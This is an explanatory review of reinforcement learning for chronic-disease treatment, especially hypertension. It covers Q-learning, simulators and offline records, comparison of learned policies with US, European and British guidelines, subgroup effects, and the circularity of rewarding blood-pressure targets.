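# Reinforcement learning for treating chronic disease: testing learned policies against clinical guidelines and differences between patients

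## How treatment policies are learned and what can be checked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems in which one decision affects the next. A program tries out decisions, or studies records of decisions people made, and adjusts how it decides according to what followed. Chronic disease is a natural application because doctors treat high blood pressure (hypertension), type 2 diabetes and coronary disease for decades and change the drugs as the patient ages and responds. The program produces a treatment policy, a rule that maps what a doctor knows about a patient at a visit to a treatment. Researchers have produced many such policies but tried few of them on patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a literature dominated by work on past data. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and judging it requires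 some understanding of how the policies are learned.

### One patient, one visit a year

A 52-year-old woman might have a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 144 mm Hg, no history of heart attack or stroke, and a yearly visit with her doctor to review her drugs. Researchers usually model a situation like hers as a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents repeated decisions using states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension*, by Marrero and Yi, gives a version typical of hypertension research.

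The patient's state is everything the model records about her at a visit: age, sex, race, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, and one of ten health conditions, which range from healthy to having survived a heart attack or stroke to dead. The action is the choice of zero to five blood-pressure drugs, each at a half or standard dose, which gives 21 options. Over the following year she may stay well, have a heart attack or stroke, or die of something else. The transition probabilities are the chances of each outcome, given her current state and drugs. They don't depend on anything earlier, so the state has to include whatever matters for choosing treatment. *Optimization of anemia treatment in hemodialysis patients via reinforcement learning* (2015) sets the same requirement for drug dosing in dialysis, and adds that part of every change in a patient's state comes from factors that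 treatment doesn't control, such as inflammation or blood loss.

The reward is the number that the program is designed to maximise. Here it is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one, and a year in worse health counts as less than one. Marrero and Yi calculate each year's reward by taking the quality weight for the patient's condition at the end of the year and subtracting a small amount for the burden of her drugs. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) uses a closely related model and sets that burden at 0.002 QALYs a year for one standard dose, equivalent to about 18 hours of full health. Even this small burden affects which patients get no treatment, because a drug is worth giving only if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden.

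Both models multiply rewards by 0.97 for each year of delay, so a healthy year ten years from now counts as 0.74 of one today. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted reward, which Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, write in essentially this form:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the patient's state today; r₀, r₁, … are the rewards of successive years under the policy; γ is the discount factor, 0.97; and E is the average over all futures the transition probabilities allow.

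### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

Trying every policy in turn is hopeless. Six living conditions and ten yearly decisions give 60 choices among 21 treatments, or about 2 × 10⁷⁹ policies for a single patient. The Bellman equation makes the problem manageable by looking one visit ahead. Let Q(s, a) be the value of giving treatment a in state s now and choosing as well as possible from the next visit on. Then

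Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the state at the next visit and the maximum runs over the treatments a′ available there. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve this backwards from the final year. Q-learning approaches the same values from experience, one step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate based on the latest year and the current estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the current estimate.

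Suppose the estimate for giving the 52-year-old one standard dose is 18.00 QALYs and α is 0.1. (Apart from 0.97 and 0.002, the numbers in this example are illustrative.) A simulated year passes without incident, so her reward is 1 − 0.002 = 0.998. The best treatment in her next state has an estimated value of 17.80. Together these give a value of 0.998 + 0.97 × 17.80 = 18.264, which is 0.264 above the current estimate. The program raises the estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 18.026.

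In the next simulated life she has a heart attack. With a quality weight of 0.80 for that year and a best value of 13.00 afterwards, the result is 0.798 + 0.97 × 13.00 = 13.408, and the estimate drops to 17.565. Neither year is much evidence about the drug, but over very many simulated years, heart attacks enter the estimate at about the rate expected on the drug. Marrero and Yi simulated 100,000 lives for each type of patient.

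The program must also keep trying treatments that look inferior, or it may settle on a mediocre one and never find a better one. Marrero and Yi have it pick treatments at random some of the time, and less often as learning proceeds, which harms no one because the patients are simulated.

### Simulated patients and past records

In *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021) built simulated patients from several sources. A published equation gives the risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), which mainly appears as heart attack or stroke. Drug effects come from pooled trials, death rates from national statistics, and quality weights from earlier studies. To predict future blood pressure and cholesterol, the researchers fitted linear regressions to data from a US national health survey.

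Each ingredient brings an assumption. Garcia and colleagues treat heart attacks and strokes as independent, assign them 70% and 30% of the ASCVD risk, and hold smoking and diabetes constant for ten years. Chen and Marrero assume that one standard dose lowers systolic pressure by 5.5 mm Hg, the risk of heart attack by 13% and the risk of stroke by 21% in every patient. Errors in such numbers carry over into the policy. Song and Marrero point out that a policy that is optimal in an estimated model may perform poorly in the real system. Optimisation can make this worse, because a program that always picks the treatment with the highest estimate tends to pick treatments whose estimates are too high.

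Offline reinforcement learning learns from records of past decisions instead of using the risk equations, and it tries nothing new on patients. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Lee and Park, 2022) applied Q-learning to South Korean health-insurance records of 14,934 people from 2003 to 2013, with 108 states and 14 drugs or drug combinations. This approach relies on assumptions about the records, three of which are described in Zhao's review.

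The records must cover the decisions that the policy recommends. If doctors almost never gave three drugs to patients with mildly raised blood pressure, no analysis of those records can show what three drugs would have done for them.

The record must also include every factor that affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. For example, a doctor may withhold a second drug because a patient is frail. Frail patients die sooner, so if the record omits frailty, treatment with one drug will look more dangerous than it is.

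Finally, the state must describe patients in enough detail. Oh and colleagues record age only as under 55 or 55 and over, and blood pressure in three levels. Two men aged 56 and 85 with the same blood pressure level, weight class, duration of diabetes and complication status therefore have the same state and get the same recommendation.

Neither learning from a simulator nor learning from patient records is safer in general. A simulator can represent treatments that doctors rarely give, but its accuracy depends on its equations. Records show how patients actually responded to drugs, but the effects of the drugs are hard to separate from the reasons doctors chose them.

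### Slow disease and stand-in measurements

The best-known medical applications of reinforcement learning are in intensive care, especially for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating sepsis adjust fluids and drugs from hour to hour, and the outcome is soon known. The most cited system, the AI Clinician, used a reward based on whether patients died within 90 days. In chronic disease, treatment decisions are less frequent and outcomes take longer to appear. The hypertension models allow one decision a year. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) expect first progress within six to eight weeks when a patient takes two blood-pressure drugs, and allow 16 weeks for metformin, a common diabetes drug. Clinics measure HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months, about once a quarter. The heart attack that treatment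 is meant to prevent may be 20 years away, too late to appear in an eleven-year database like the Korean one.

Researchers therefore often reward a policy for improving a marker, a measurement that stands in for the disease. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, reward how quickly patients reach control, for instance a blood pressure below 130/80 mm Hg. They consider chronic care the easier problem because markers arrive regularly, while deaths are rare, and because a patient generates dozens to hundreds of decision points a year. That count fits their broad definition of an action, which includes appointments, outreach calls and home measurements. Prescriptions change much less often. Oh and colleagues combine rewards based on outcomes and markers, deducting from a patient's QALYs for complications and for raised blood pressure itself.

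A marker is useful to the extent that improving it prevents disease. The evidence for blood pressure is unusually good. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual data on 344,716 participants in 48 randomised trials. Lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%, and larger reductions went with proportionally larger effects. There was no reliable sign that the effect depended on starting pressure or on earlier cardiovascular disease. These results support using blood pressure as a reward on average, but leave open whether each 5 mm Hg reduction benefits every patient equally.

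### Three checks on a learned policy

Before anyone uses a policy to treat patients, researchers can estimate its outcomes, compare its decisions with those of a guideline or doctors, and break the results down by patient subgroup.

**Estimated outcomes.** With a simulator, researchers run the policy on many simulated patients and count QALYs, heart attacks and strokes. With patient records, they need off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform using data produced under another policy, usually the doctors' own. A simulated advantage over a guideline deserves some suspicion when the same model was used for training and testing, because the optimal policy for a model cannot score below any other policy in that model. Only the size of the advantage is informative. Zhao warns more generally against describing a high estimated reward as clinical improvement, since the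 estimate leaves out whether patients take the tablets and whether doctors accept the advice.

**Comparison with current practice.** Researchers can write a clinical guideline as a rule that a computer applies to every patient, then see where the learned policy departs from it. They can also measure concordance, the share of decisions on which the policy and the prescribing doctor agree. A program that simply copied doctors would score 100% and improve nothing, so high concordance is poor evidence of benefit, although it makes a policy look reasonable and easy to accept. A policy could help or harm patients where it disagrees with their doctors, and concordance does not distinguish between the two.

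**Results by subgroup.** If nine patients in ten gain 0.05 QALYs under a policy and the tenth loses 0.20, the average is still a gain of 0.025. Zhao lists harm to smaller groups among the things an average can hide, and cautions that a noisy finding of no difference between groups does not show that the effects are equal. The choice of subgroups matters because patients can differ in two ways that call for different evidence.

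### Baseline risk and response to a drug

Suppose one patient has a 5% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years and another has a 20% risk. Each takes a drug that lowers systolic pressure by about 5 mm Hg, which cuts the risk by a tenth according to the figure from Adler and colleagues. The low-risk patient's risk falls from 5% to 4.5% and the high-risk patient's from 20% to 18%, so the absolute benefit is four times as large for the high-risk patient even though the relative reduction is the same. If an event means a loss of 4 QALYs (an assumption for this example) and the burden of taking the drug for ten years is 0.02 QALYs, the low-risk patient's expected benefit exactly equals the burden. The table adds two cases in which the drug works less well in the high-risk patient.

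| Patient | Ten-year risk without drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | QALYs gained, after drug burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, usual response | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.000 |
| High risk, usual response | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points | 0.060 |
| High risk, half the response | 20% | 5% | 1.0 point | 0.020 |
| High risk, very weak response | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points | −0.004 |

A simulator like Chen and Marrero's contains only patients like those in the top two rows, who differ in baseline risk but respond the same way to a given dose. A policy trained on it can learn to treat high-risk patients more intensively, and researchers may fairly call it personalised. But it would also keep treating the patient in the bottom row, for whom the drug does slightly more harm than good.

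Groups of patients can respond differently to the same treatment. Nazarzadeh, Bidel and colleagues (2022), in *Blood pressure-lowering treatment for prevention of major cardiovascular diseases*, analysed 51 trials with 358,533 participants, 29% of whom had type 2 diabetes. A 5 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure lowered the rate of major cardiovascular events by 6% in people with diabetes and by 11% in people without it. The absolute benefit was similar because people with diabetes started from a higher risk, which roughly offset their smaller relative reduction. A simulator that included this higher risk but applied the same relative reduction to everyone would overstate the benefit for people with diabetes. A reward measured in mm Hg would be about right for cardiovascular events in these trials, though only by coincidence. It would overstate the benefit to people with diabetes for cardiovascular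 death, where their absolute benefit was smaller.

When the same treatment affects patients differently, the differences are called heterogeneous treatment effects. The evidence is much firmer for differences that follow from baseline risk than for those found by predicting each patient's response directly. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compares two types of blood-pressure drug, thiazide diuretics and ACE inhibitors, in three observational databases. Among patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice between the drugs made a negligible absolute difference to the main outcomes. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that looked for heterogeneous effects in randomised trials. Claims that benefit varies with baseline risk met their criteria for credibility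 in 87% of cases, compared with 32% for models that tried to predict each patient's response directly.

The comparison somewhat favours baseline risk by design, as Selby and colleagues acknowledge. Their criteria reward a single factor with strong prior support, whereas most of the response models searched through many factors with little prior support. Still, only 10 of the 41 response-model analyses tested their predictions on data from other patients, the step that did most to make such a claim believable.

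## Hypertension guidelines as decision rules

The main hypertension guidelines already base drug treatment partly on baseline risk, and good evidence supports this. Rahimi and colleagues pooled individual patient data from trials and found that selecting patients by predicted cardiovascular risk worked better than selecting them by blood pressure alone, except among patients with diabetes or established cardiovascular disease. A guideline is also a treatment policy, and how well a learned policy compares with it depends on which guideline researchers choose and how they code its text.

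### The US rules of 2017 and 2025

Marrero and Yi used the 2017 guideline from the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) as their comparator. The *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025), written for the same two bodies and 11 other societies, replaced it. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance* (Gulati, Moore and Cibotti-Sun, 2025) shows the main changes side by side. Both versions define stage 1 hypertension as a systolic pressure of 130–139 mm Hg or a diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) of 80–89, and stage 2 as a systolic pressure of at least 140 or a diastolic pressure of at least 90.

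| Decision | 2017 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | Start drugs | Start drugs |
| Stage 1, higher risk | Start drugs if the patient has cardiovascular disease, diabetes, kidney disease or a ten-year risk of at least 10%, or is 65 or over with a systolic pressure of at least 130 | Start drugs if the patient has cardiovascular disease, diabetes, kidney disease or a ten-year risk of at least 7.5% |
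| Stage 1, lower risk | Lifestyle changes, with a new check after 3–6 months; no drugs below 140/90 | Lifestyle changes for 3–6 months, then drugs if pressure is still at least 130/80 |
| Risk calculator | Pooled Cohort Equations (heart attack and stroke) | PREVENT (heart attack, stroke and heart failure) |
| Target | Below 130/80 | Below 130/80, with encouragement to bring systolic pressure below 120 |
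| First prescription | Two drugs at stage 2 if pressure is more than 20/10 above target; otherwise one is reasonable | Two drugs at stage 2, ideally in one pill; one is reasonable at stage 1 |
| If pressure stays above target | Raise the dose or add a drug | Raise the dose or add a drug |

Jones and colleagues treat a 7.5% risk on PREVENT as roughly equivalent to 10% on the older equations, so the 2017 and 2025 rules recommend immediate drug treatment for many of the same people. The larger change affects people with stage 1 hypertension and lower risk, who now qualify for a drug if lifestyle changes fail. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* estimates that up to 19.0 million more US adults are eligible for treatment, depending on how many of them lower their blood pressure without drugs. A learned policy that seemed to undertreat or overtreat these people under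 the 2017 rule could be judged quite differently under the 2025 rule.

### One patient under five guidelines

Consider a 55-year-old man whose clinic readings average 135/85 mm Hg. He has no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease. His ten-year risk is moderate: 8% on the Pooled Cohort Equations, 6% on PREVENT and 6% on SCORE2, the European calculator. (These scores are illustrative.)

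Europe has two current guidelines, one from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) and one from the European Society of Hypertension (ESH, 2023). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published its own in 2019 and revised it in 2023. All three set the threshold for hypertension at a clinic blood pressure of 140/90 mmHg. Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026) compare the ESC and ESH guidelines with the new US rules in a commentary for European kidney specialists.

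| Guideline | At the first visit | If still 135/85 after 3–6 months | Target for most treated patients his age |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2017 | Lifestyle changes | No drug | Below 130/80 |
| US 2025 | Lifestyle changes | Start one drug | Below 130/80, ideally below 120 systolic |
| ESC 2024 | Lifestyle changes and a search for other risk factors | Start drugs only if those factors make him high-risk | 120–129/70–79 |
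| ESH 2023 | Lifestyle changes | No drug | Below 130/80, without aiming below 120/70 |
| NICE | Lifestyle advice | No drug | Below 140/90 |

The 2025 US rule is the only one certain to lead to a prescription for him. Under the ESC rule, a doctor considers further factors when risk is 5–10%, such as family history, autoimmune disease or coronary artery calcium. If his risk were slightly higher, at 8% on PREVENT and 11% on the older equations, he would start a drug at once under both US rules. But the ESC rule would allow three months for lifestyle changes first, even if his doctor judged him high-risk.

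The guidelines also disagree about how far to lower blood pressure. Suppose the patient takes a drug and his systolic pressure falls to 124. Jones and colleagues encourage doctors to go below 120, whereas the ESH advises them not to aim that low. His pressure already met NICE's target before he started the drug.

His diagnosis also depends on where he has his blood pressure measured. NICE requires a raised clinic reading and then an average of at least 135/85 at home or on a portable monitor. If 135/85 were his home average and his clinic readings were above 140/90, he would have hypertension under the British rule, and his doctor would consider drugs. Researchers who apply that rule to patient records need to know where each reading was taken.

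### What the text leaves to the programmer

A programmed decision rule must cover every possible patient, including those for whom the guideline text is ambiguous. A woman with a blood pressure of 150/84 has stage 2 hypertension by the 2025 definition, which requires a high systolic *or* diastolic pressure. But the recommendation to start with two drugs describes stage 2 as at least 140 *and* at least 90. Read literally, both this recommendation and the one-drug recommendation for stage 1 exclude her. The explanatory text adds a third version, in which candidates for two drugs are non-frail adults at least 20 mm Hg systolic and 10 mm Hg diastolic above target. Most doctors would probably settle this quickly, but a programmer has to choose one reading and apply it to thousands of simulated patients.

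The choice of dose is also left open. For lisinopril, a common ACE inhibitor, Jones and colleagues give a usual range of 10–40 mg a day. If one drug isn't enough, they advise raising the dose and adding other drugs "as needed", but they don't specify when to do which. In a simulator that offers half and standard doses, a programmer could write a guideline policy that raises the first drug to the highest available dose before adding a second, or one that adds the second drug sooner. The two policies would differ in side effects and in the burden of taking tablets.

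Timing causes a different problem. The 2025 rule allows three to six months for lifestyle changes, and uses an average of at least two readings at each of at least two visits to determine whether a patient has reached target. Marrero and Yi's model has only one decision a year, so the drug must start either immediately or after a full year, and neither matches the rule.

Frailty and side effects require clinical judgement. In the US guideline, Jones and colleagues ask doctors to weigh benefits and harms with patients who are frail and older or have a short life expectancy, but give no frailty score at which the target should change. The ESH gives separate guidance for four age ranges, which is easier to code. Jones and colleagues say that an expected fall in kidney function of up to 30% after starting certain drugs is usually no reason to stop them, but they give no comparable number for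 dizziness or fatigue. In the trials behind the target of 130, serious harms were uncommon, with one extra case of low blood pressure for every 508 patients treated to the lower target. The rate may be higher in frail patients outside the trials.

Patient preference is even harder to capture in a decision rule, since two people with identical records may reasonably choose differently. Some patients also accept a prescription but don't take the drug. Jones and colleagues report that up to half of patients no longer take their blood-pressure drugs as prescribed after a year. A simulator in which everyone follows the guideline perfectly is therefore a poor model of what happens in clinics.

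### Strength of advice and strength of evidence

Jones and colleagues give each recommendation a class and a level of evidence. The class is the strength of the recommendation, from 1 (strong) through 2a and 2b (weak) to 3 (no benefit, or harm). The level is the quality of the evidence, from A (high-quality trials) down to C (limited data or expert opinion).

Starting drugs at a systolic pressure of 140 is a class 1 recommendation with level A evidence. Starting them at a diastolic pressure of 80 in high-risk patients is also class 1, but it is based on limited data because no trial has enrolled people solely because their diastolic pressure was that high.

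The recommendation that would put the 55-year-old on a drug is also class 1, based on moderate-quality evidence from randomised trials. Yet the supporting text reports "limited data about the net benefit" for people like him. It relies on PREVER-Prevention, a trial in people whose blood pressure was still slightly raised after three months of lifestyle changes. Participants took either a placebo or low doses of two diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove salt and water. The diuretics lowered blood pressure, prevented some cases of hypertension and reduced the muscle mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. These are all markers, so the trial does not show that treatment prevents heart attacks or strokes in such patients. It also tested two drugs together, whereas the 2025 rule would start him on one.

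Jones and colleagues cite the same trial for his target of below 130, but make that recommendation only class 2b, so the target is weakly recommended even though the advice to start treatment is strong. According to Kanbay and colleagues, the guideline describes drug treatment for lower-risk patients as "reasonable", which is milder than the class 1 wording.

A program that turns every class 1 recommendation into a fixed command loses these differences in the strength of evidence. A learned policy that gives no drug to the 55-year-old departs from the guideline where the trials leave room for doubt, whereas withholding drugs from a stroke survivor with a systolic pressure of 165 would contradict much stronger evidence. Counting disagreements with the guideline gives both decisions the same weight.

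### Four uses of a guideline

To compare a learned policy with a guideline, researchers apply both to the same patients. Marrero and Yi do this in simulation, and their learned policies gain more QALYs than the 2017 guideline. They reduce that guideline to two rules: give drugs at stage 1 if the ten-year risk exceeds 10%, and treat stage 2 until pressure falls below the stage 1 range. They also calculate risk with a revised version of the Pooled Cohort Equations, so the 10% cut-off may select different people than it would with the original equations. Such a comparison tests the coded version of the guideline, which may do better or worse than a doctor who follows the text with judgement.

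A guideline can also serve as a **hard limit** that removes certain treatments from the program's choices. A good candidate for removal is the combination of an ACE inhibitor and an angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB), since both act on the same hormone system. In high-quality trials, combining them raised the risk of kidney disease and of dangerously high potassium, and Jones and colleagues advise against it. A limit that required drugs for everyone above 130/80 would be much harder to defend, because the program could never learn that some low-risk patients do better without them. Either limit guarantees that the policy follows the guideline on that point, so this agreement should not be counted as a finding.

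The third use of a guideline is to produce **training labels**. The programmer applies the guideline to each patient in a dataset and trains a model to predict the resulting treatment. An accuracy of 98% then measures only how often the model matches the coded guideline, including any mistakes in it. The model may still be useful, for example if it can work from messy clinical notes.

Finally, a guideline can supply the **reward**, so that the program earns points when a patient reaches the guideline's target. Using the guideline this way makes the policy hard to test.

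### Why reaching the target is a circular test

Suppose a clinic can intensify treatment for only 100 of its 200 patients. Half of the patients have a systolic pressure of 132 mm Hg and a 5% ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The other half have a pressure of 165 mm Hg and a 20% risk. The extra treatment lowers pressure by 10 mm Hg. If each 5 mm Hg reduction cuts risk by a tenth, as Adler and colleagues found, the treatment reduces each patient's risk by about 19%.

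Treating the first group brings all 100 patients to the target and prevents about one event over ten years. Treating the second lowers their pressure to 155, so nobody reaches the target, but it prevents about four events. A program rewarded for getting patients to the target would choose the first group, and counting controlled patients would confirm that choice because the test measures the same thing as the reward. A high count shows that the program learned to earn its reward. Judging whether the reward was a good one requires data on outcomes it left out, such as strokes, falls, kidney injury and deaths.

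The definition of controlled blood pressure also varies. A US quality measure for 2024, listed by the eCQI Resource Center, counts blood pressure as controlled if the patient's latest reading is below 140/90. A policy trained on that measure gets no additional reward for intensifying treatment at 138/88, although the 2025 guideline calls for more treatment at that level.

### A policy rewarded for time to control

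Singh and colleagues centre their work on this kind of reward. For hypertension, their program earns 1 point when systolic pressure has fallen by 15 mm Hg, another 1.5 points when it has fallen by 25 mm Hg, and 2.5 points when it has stayed below 130 for four weeks. Later points count for less, so the program scores higher by lowering pressure sooner. The tiers resemble the payment targets of ACCESS, a US Medicare scheme that began in July 2026. Oddly, before discounting and small penalties for actions, the program earns as much for taking a patient from 180 to 155 as for taking one from 140 to 128 and keeping them there for four weeks.

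The researchers tested the method on simulated populations of 2,000 patients each. Each week the program chose one of three levels of medication and whether to contact the patient, for example with a call. The training records came from simulated clinicians. Half of the patients had clinicians who were slow to intensify treatment, 30% had faster ones, and 20% had fast ones who also contacted patients often.

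Ordinary offline Q-learning gave all these records equal weight, while the proposed method gave more weight to records from clinicians whose patients had done well. By the paper's formula, a record from the best group was about 245 times as likely to enter training as one from the slow group. The researchers also tried a simpler reward, given at the end of the simulation according to whether the patient's condition was then controlled.

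| Policy | Hypertension controlled | Diabetes controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy (the simulated clinicians) | 14% | 27% |
| Ordinary offline learning, tiered reward | 14% | 16% |
| Weighted learning, tiered reward | 12% | 17% |
| Weighted learning, end-of-run reward | 18% | 42% |

The main result is a 15-point gain in diabetes control, from 27% to 42%. Singh and colleagues' results don't support their claim that this gain came mainly from the weighting. With the tiered reward, weighting raised diabetes control by only one point and did not improve hypertension control. The large gain appeared when they also switched to the end-of-run reward, and they report no unweighted policy with that reward. Policies trained with the paper's proposed time-to-control reward did worse than the simulated clinicians in diabetes, with or without weighting.

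Ordinary offline learning scored 11 points below the behaviour policy in diabetes. The researchers attribute this to the program imitating average clinicians, but a program that copied the clinicians' mixture of decisions would have scored about the same as the clinicians. They also suggest that the tiered reward gave too much credit for partial improvement, which fits the results better. Under either explanation, learning from records can produce a worse policy than the one that generated them.

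The simulator's assumptions also shaped what the program could learn, and they largely determine the benefit of contacting patients. Every hypertensive patient has an untreated systolic pressure of at least 135, and pressure returns to its untreated level in any week when the patient skips the drug. Staying below 130 for four weeks therefore almost always requires taking the drug in all four. A patient with the average adherence of 70% does so about 24% of the time. Contact raises adherence by 30 percentage points, to a maximum of 98%, which raises the chance to about 92%.

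The target helps determine which clinicians count as good, since their scores include a bonus for each controlled patient. It also defines the largest reward and is the main measure of success. The simulated patients can't have strokes, falls or side effects, so a policy that overtreated them would receive only a small penalty for changing the medication.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the approach. Altitude, where they work, names Singh and his co-author Abhishek Gupta as its leaders and lists several venture-capital investors. The company sells a platform for improving clinicians' performance, and the paper's method depends on scoring that performance. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't show how large any benefit would be in practice, and they call for tests on real records and then in clinics. Those tests would need to count harms and cardiovascular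 events as well as patients whose blood pressure is controlled.

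## Simulated hypertension treatment compared with the US guideline

A reward measured in QALYs avoids the circular test, because a program is rewarded for reaching a blood-pressure target only if fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths follow. Garcia and colleagues used such a reward to compare optimised treatment policies with the 2017 US guideline in a simulated population representing 66.5 million adults. Their best policy gained about 12 days of full health per person over the guideline, mostly among people whom the guideline would not treat with drugs.

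### The simulated population

The patients come from 4,590 records in a national health survey. All are Black or white adults aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart attack or stroke. At the start, 41% have normal blood pressure, 19% have elevated pressure (systolic 120–129 mm Hg and diastolic below 80), 25% have stage 1 hypertension, and 15% have stage 2.

Each patient faces ten yearly decisions and is in one of ten health conditions at any time. Six are living conditions: healthy, a heart attack this year, a stroke this year, a past heart attack, a past stroke, or a history of both. The other four record death and its cause. A heart attack triples the odds of another. A stroke triples the odds of another stroke in patients under 60 and doubles them in older patients.

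The policy can choose among 196 treatments, each consisting of up to five standard doses drawn from five types of drug. The model rules out combining an ACE inhibitor with an ARB, but it allows repeated doses of the same drug. Garcia and colleagues report that when the optimised policies prescribe four doses, they most often choose four doses of an ARB. A doctor would normally have added a different type of drug well before that point. The policies favour ARBs because these have the largest estimated effect in the model. The researchers concede that the drug types differ little and that in practice the choice would often depend on side effects. The number of drugs is therefore more informative than the type.

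As in Marrero and Yi's model, the yearly reward consists of a quality weight and a drug burden (0.0020 to 0.0022 QALYs per drug in this model). After the tenth year, the model adds a terminal reward for the patient's remaining life expectancy, which is lower for people who have had a heart attack or stroke.

Two hard limits in the model also affect the results. Patients cannot receive drugs when their systolic pressure is below 120 or their diastolic pressure is below 55, and they must always receive them above 150/90. Hardly anyone with normal blood pressure gets a drug under any policy, but this should not count as a finding because it follows largely from the first limit.

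Garcia and colleagues supply the transition probabilities and solve for the best policy exactly, so no learning takes place. The results show what a learning program would find in this model if it learned perfectly.

### Policies that never treat sicker patients less

An optimal policy can recommend less treatment for a sicker patient, which doctors may find hard to accept. A monotone policy can't do this. The researchers rank the living conditions by severity, from healthy through heart attack and stroke to a history of both, and rank the treatments by how much they are expected to reduce risk. A policy π is monotone if

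π(s) ≤ π(s′) whenever s ≤ s′

so that a patient in a worse condition s′ gets at least as strong a treatment as a patient in condition s. With six living conditions and 196 treatments, about 85 billion of the 57 trillion possible policies for a single year are monotone, or one in 670.

Ranking every drug combination is somewhat artificial when the drugs are so similar. Garcia and colleagues therefore also define class-ordered monotone policies, which rank groups of conditions and groups of treatments. They group treatments by the number of drugs, so a class-ordered policy may switch a patient from a beta-blocker to an ACE inhibitor after a stroke. A monotone policy doesn't allow this switch, because the ACE inhibitor has a slightly smaller expected effect. Under both kinds of policy, treatment may never decrease from one year to the next.

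These restrictions can only lower the expected reward. The price of interpretability is the amount lost:

price = J(best policy of any kind) − J(best policy of the permitted kind)

where J is the expected total of discounted QALYs. The price averages 15.55 QALYs per 100,000 people for monotone policies and 15.38 for class-ordered ones. That is about 80 minutes of full health per person in both cases, and the difference between them is less than a minute. The difference is statistically significant, but no patient would notice it.

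### Twelve days per person

The unconstrained optimal policy gains 3,262 discounted QALYs per 100,000 people over the guideline and prevents 306 heart attacks and strokes in ten years. The table converts the gains to days and shows how much each group contributes to the total.

| Starting blood pressure | Share of population | QALYs gained per 100,000 | Days gained per person | Events prevented per 100,000 | Share of total gain |
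|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 19% | 5,603 | 20 | 518 | 32% |
| Stage 1 | 25% | 7,392 | 27 | 692 | 56% |
| Stage 2 | 15% | 2,451 | 9 | 241 | 11% |
| Everyone, including normal | 100% | 3,262 | 12 | 306 | 100% |

The 12-day gain is an average across patients. About one person in 327 avoids a heart attack or stroke and may gain years, while most of the others who take extra drugs have the burden of treatment without the benefit.

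The totals amount to 10.7 QALYs gained per event prevented. Even a death in the first year removes only about 8.8 discounted QALYs from the ten-year period, so a large part of the gain must come from the terminal reward. The gain therefore depends on life tables and on assumptions about survival after a heart attack or stroke, as well as on the ten simulated years.

Garcia and colleagues write that patients with stage 2 hypertension benefit most from treatment, but the table shows the smallest gains for these patients. The guideline already treats them, so there is less room to improve their treatment through better optimisation.

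### Learning an ordered policy from simulated lives

Marrero and Yi drop the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. Their method, monotone Q-learning, estimates the value of each treatment from simulated lives and keeps the treatments in order as it learns:

1. The program sets all its estimates to zero and starts a simulated patient in good health.
2. Each year it works out which treatments the ordering permits. If it last gave treatment 4 to healthy patients and treatment 9 to patients with a past stroke, a patient with a past heart attack can get only treatments 4 to 9.
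3. It usually picks the permitted treatment with the highest estimate, and otherwise picks a permitted treatment at random.
4. It simulates the year and updates the estimate with the usual Q-learning rule.
5. After 100,000 lives, it chooses one treatment for each condition and year. The choices must give the largest possible total of estimated values without giving a sicker patient less treatment.

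Marrero and Yi offer a proof that the result converges to the best monotone policy as the number of simulated lives grows without limit. The proof has a gap in its last step, which weights every health condition equally. The best monotone policy, as Garcia and colleagues define it, depends on which conditions patients start in and gives little weight to conditions that few patients reach. The two methods can therefore produce different policies even with unlimited simulation. This may help explain why the learned policies tend to treat healthy patients less intensively than the best monotone policy does.

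The program also explores little. In the published algorithm, the chance of a random choice is 1/2 in the first life, 1/3 in the second and 1/100,001 in the last. That makes about 110 random choices over the whole run, out of as many as a million decisions. A patient who stays healthy for ten years has 210 combinations of treatment and year to try. Because all estimates start at zero and rewards are positive, the program will rarely pick an untried treatment except at random. If Marrero and Yi followed this schedule, the program probably never tried some of the treatments.

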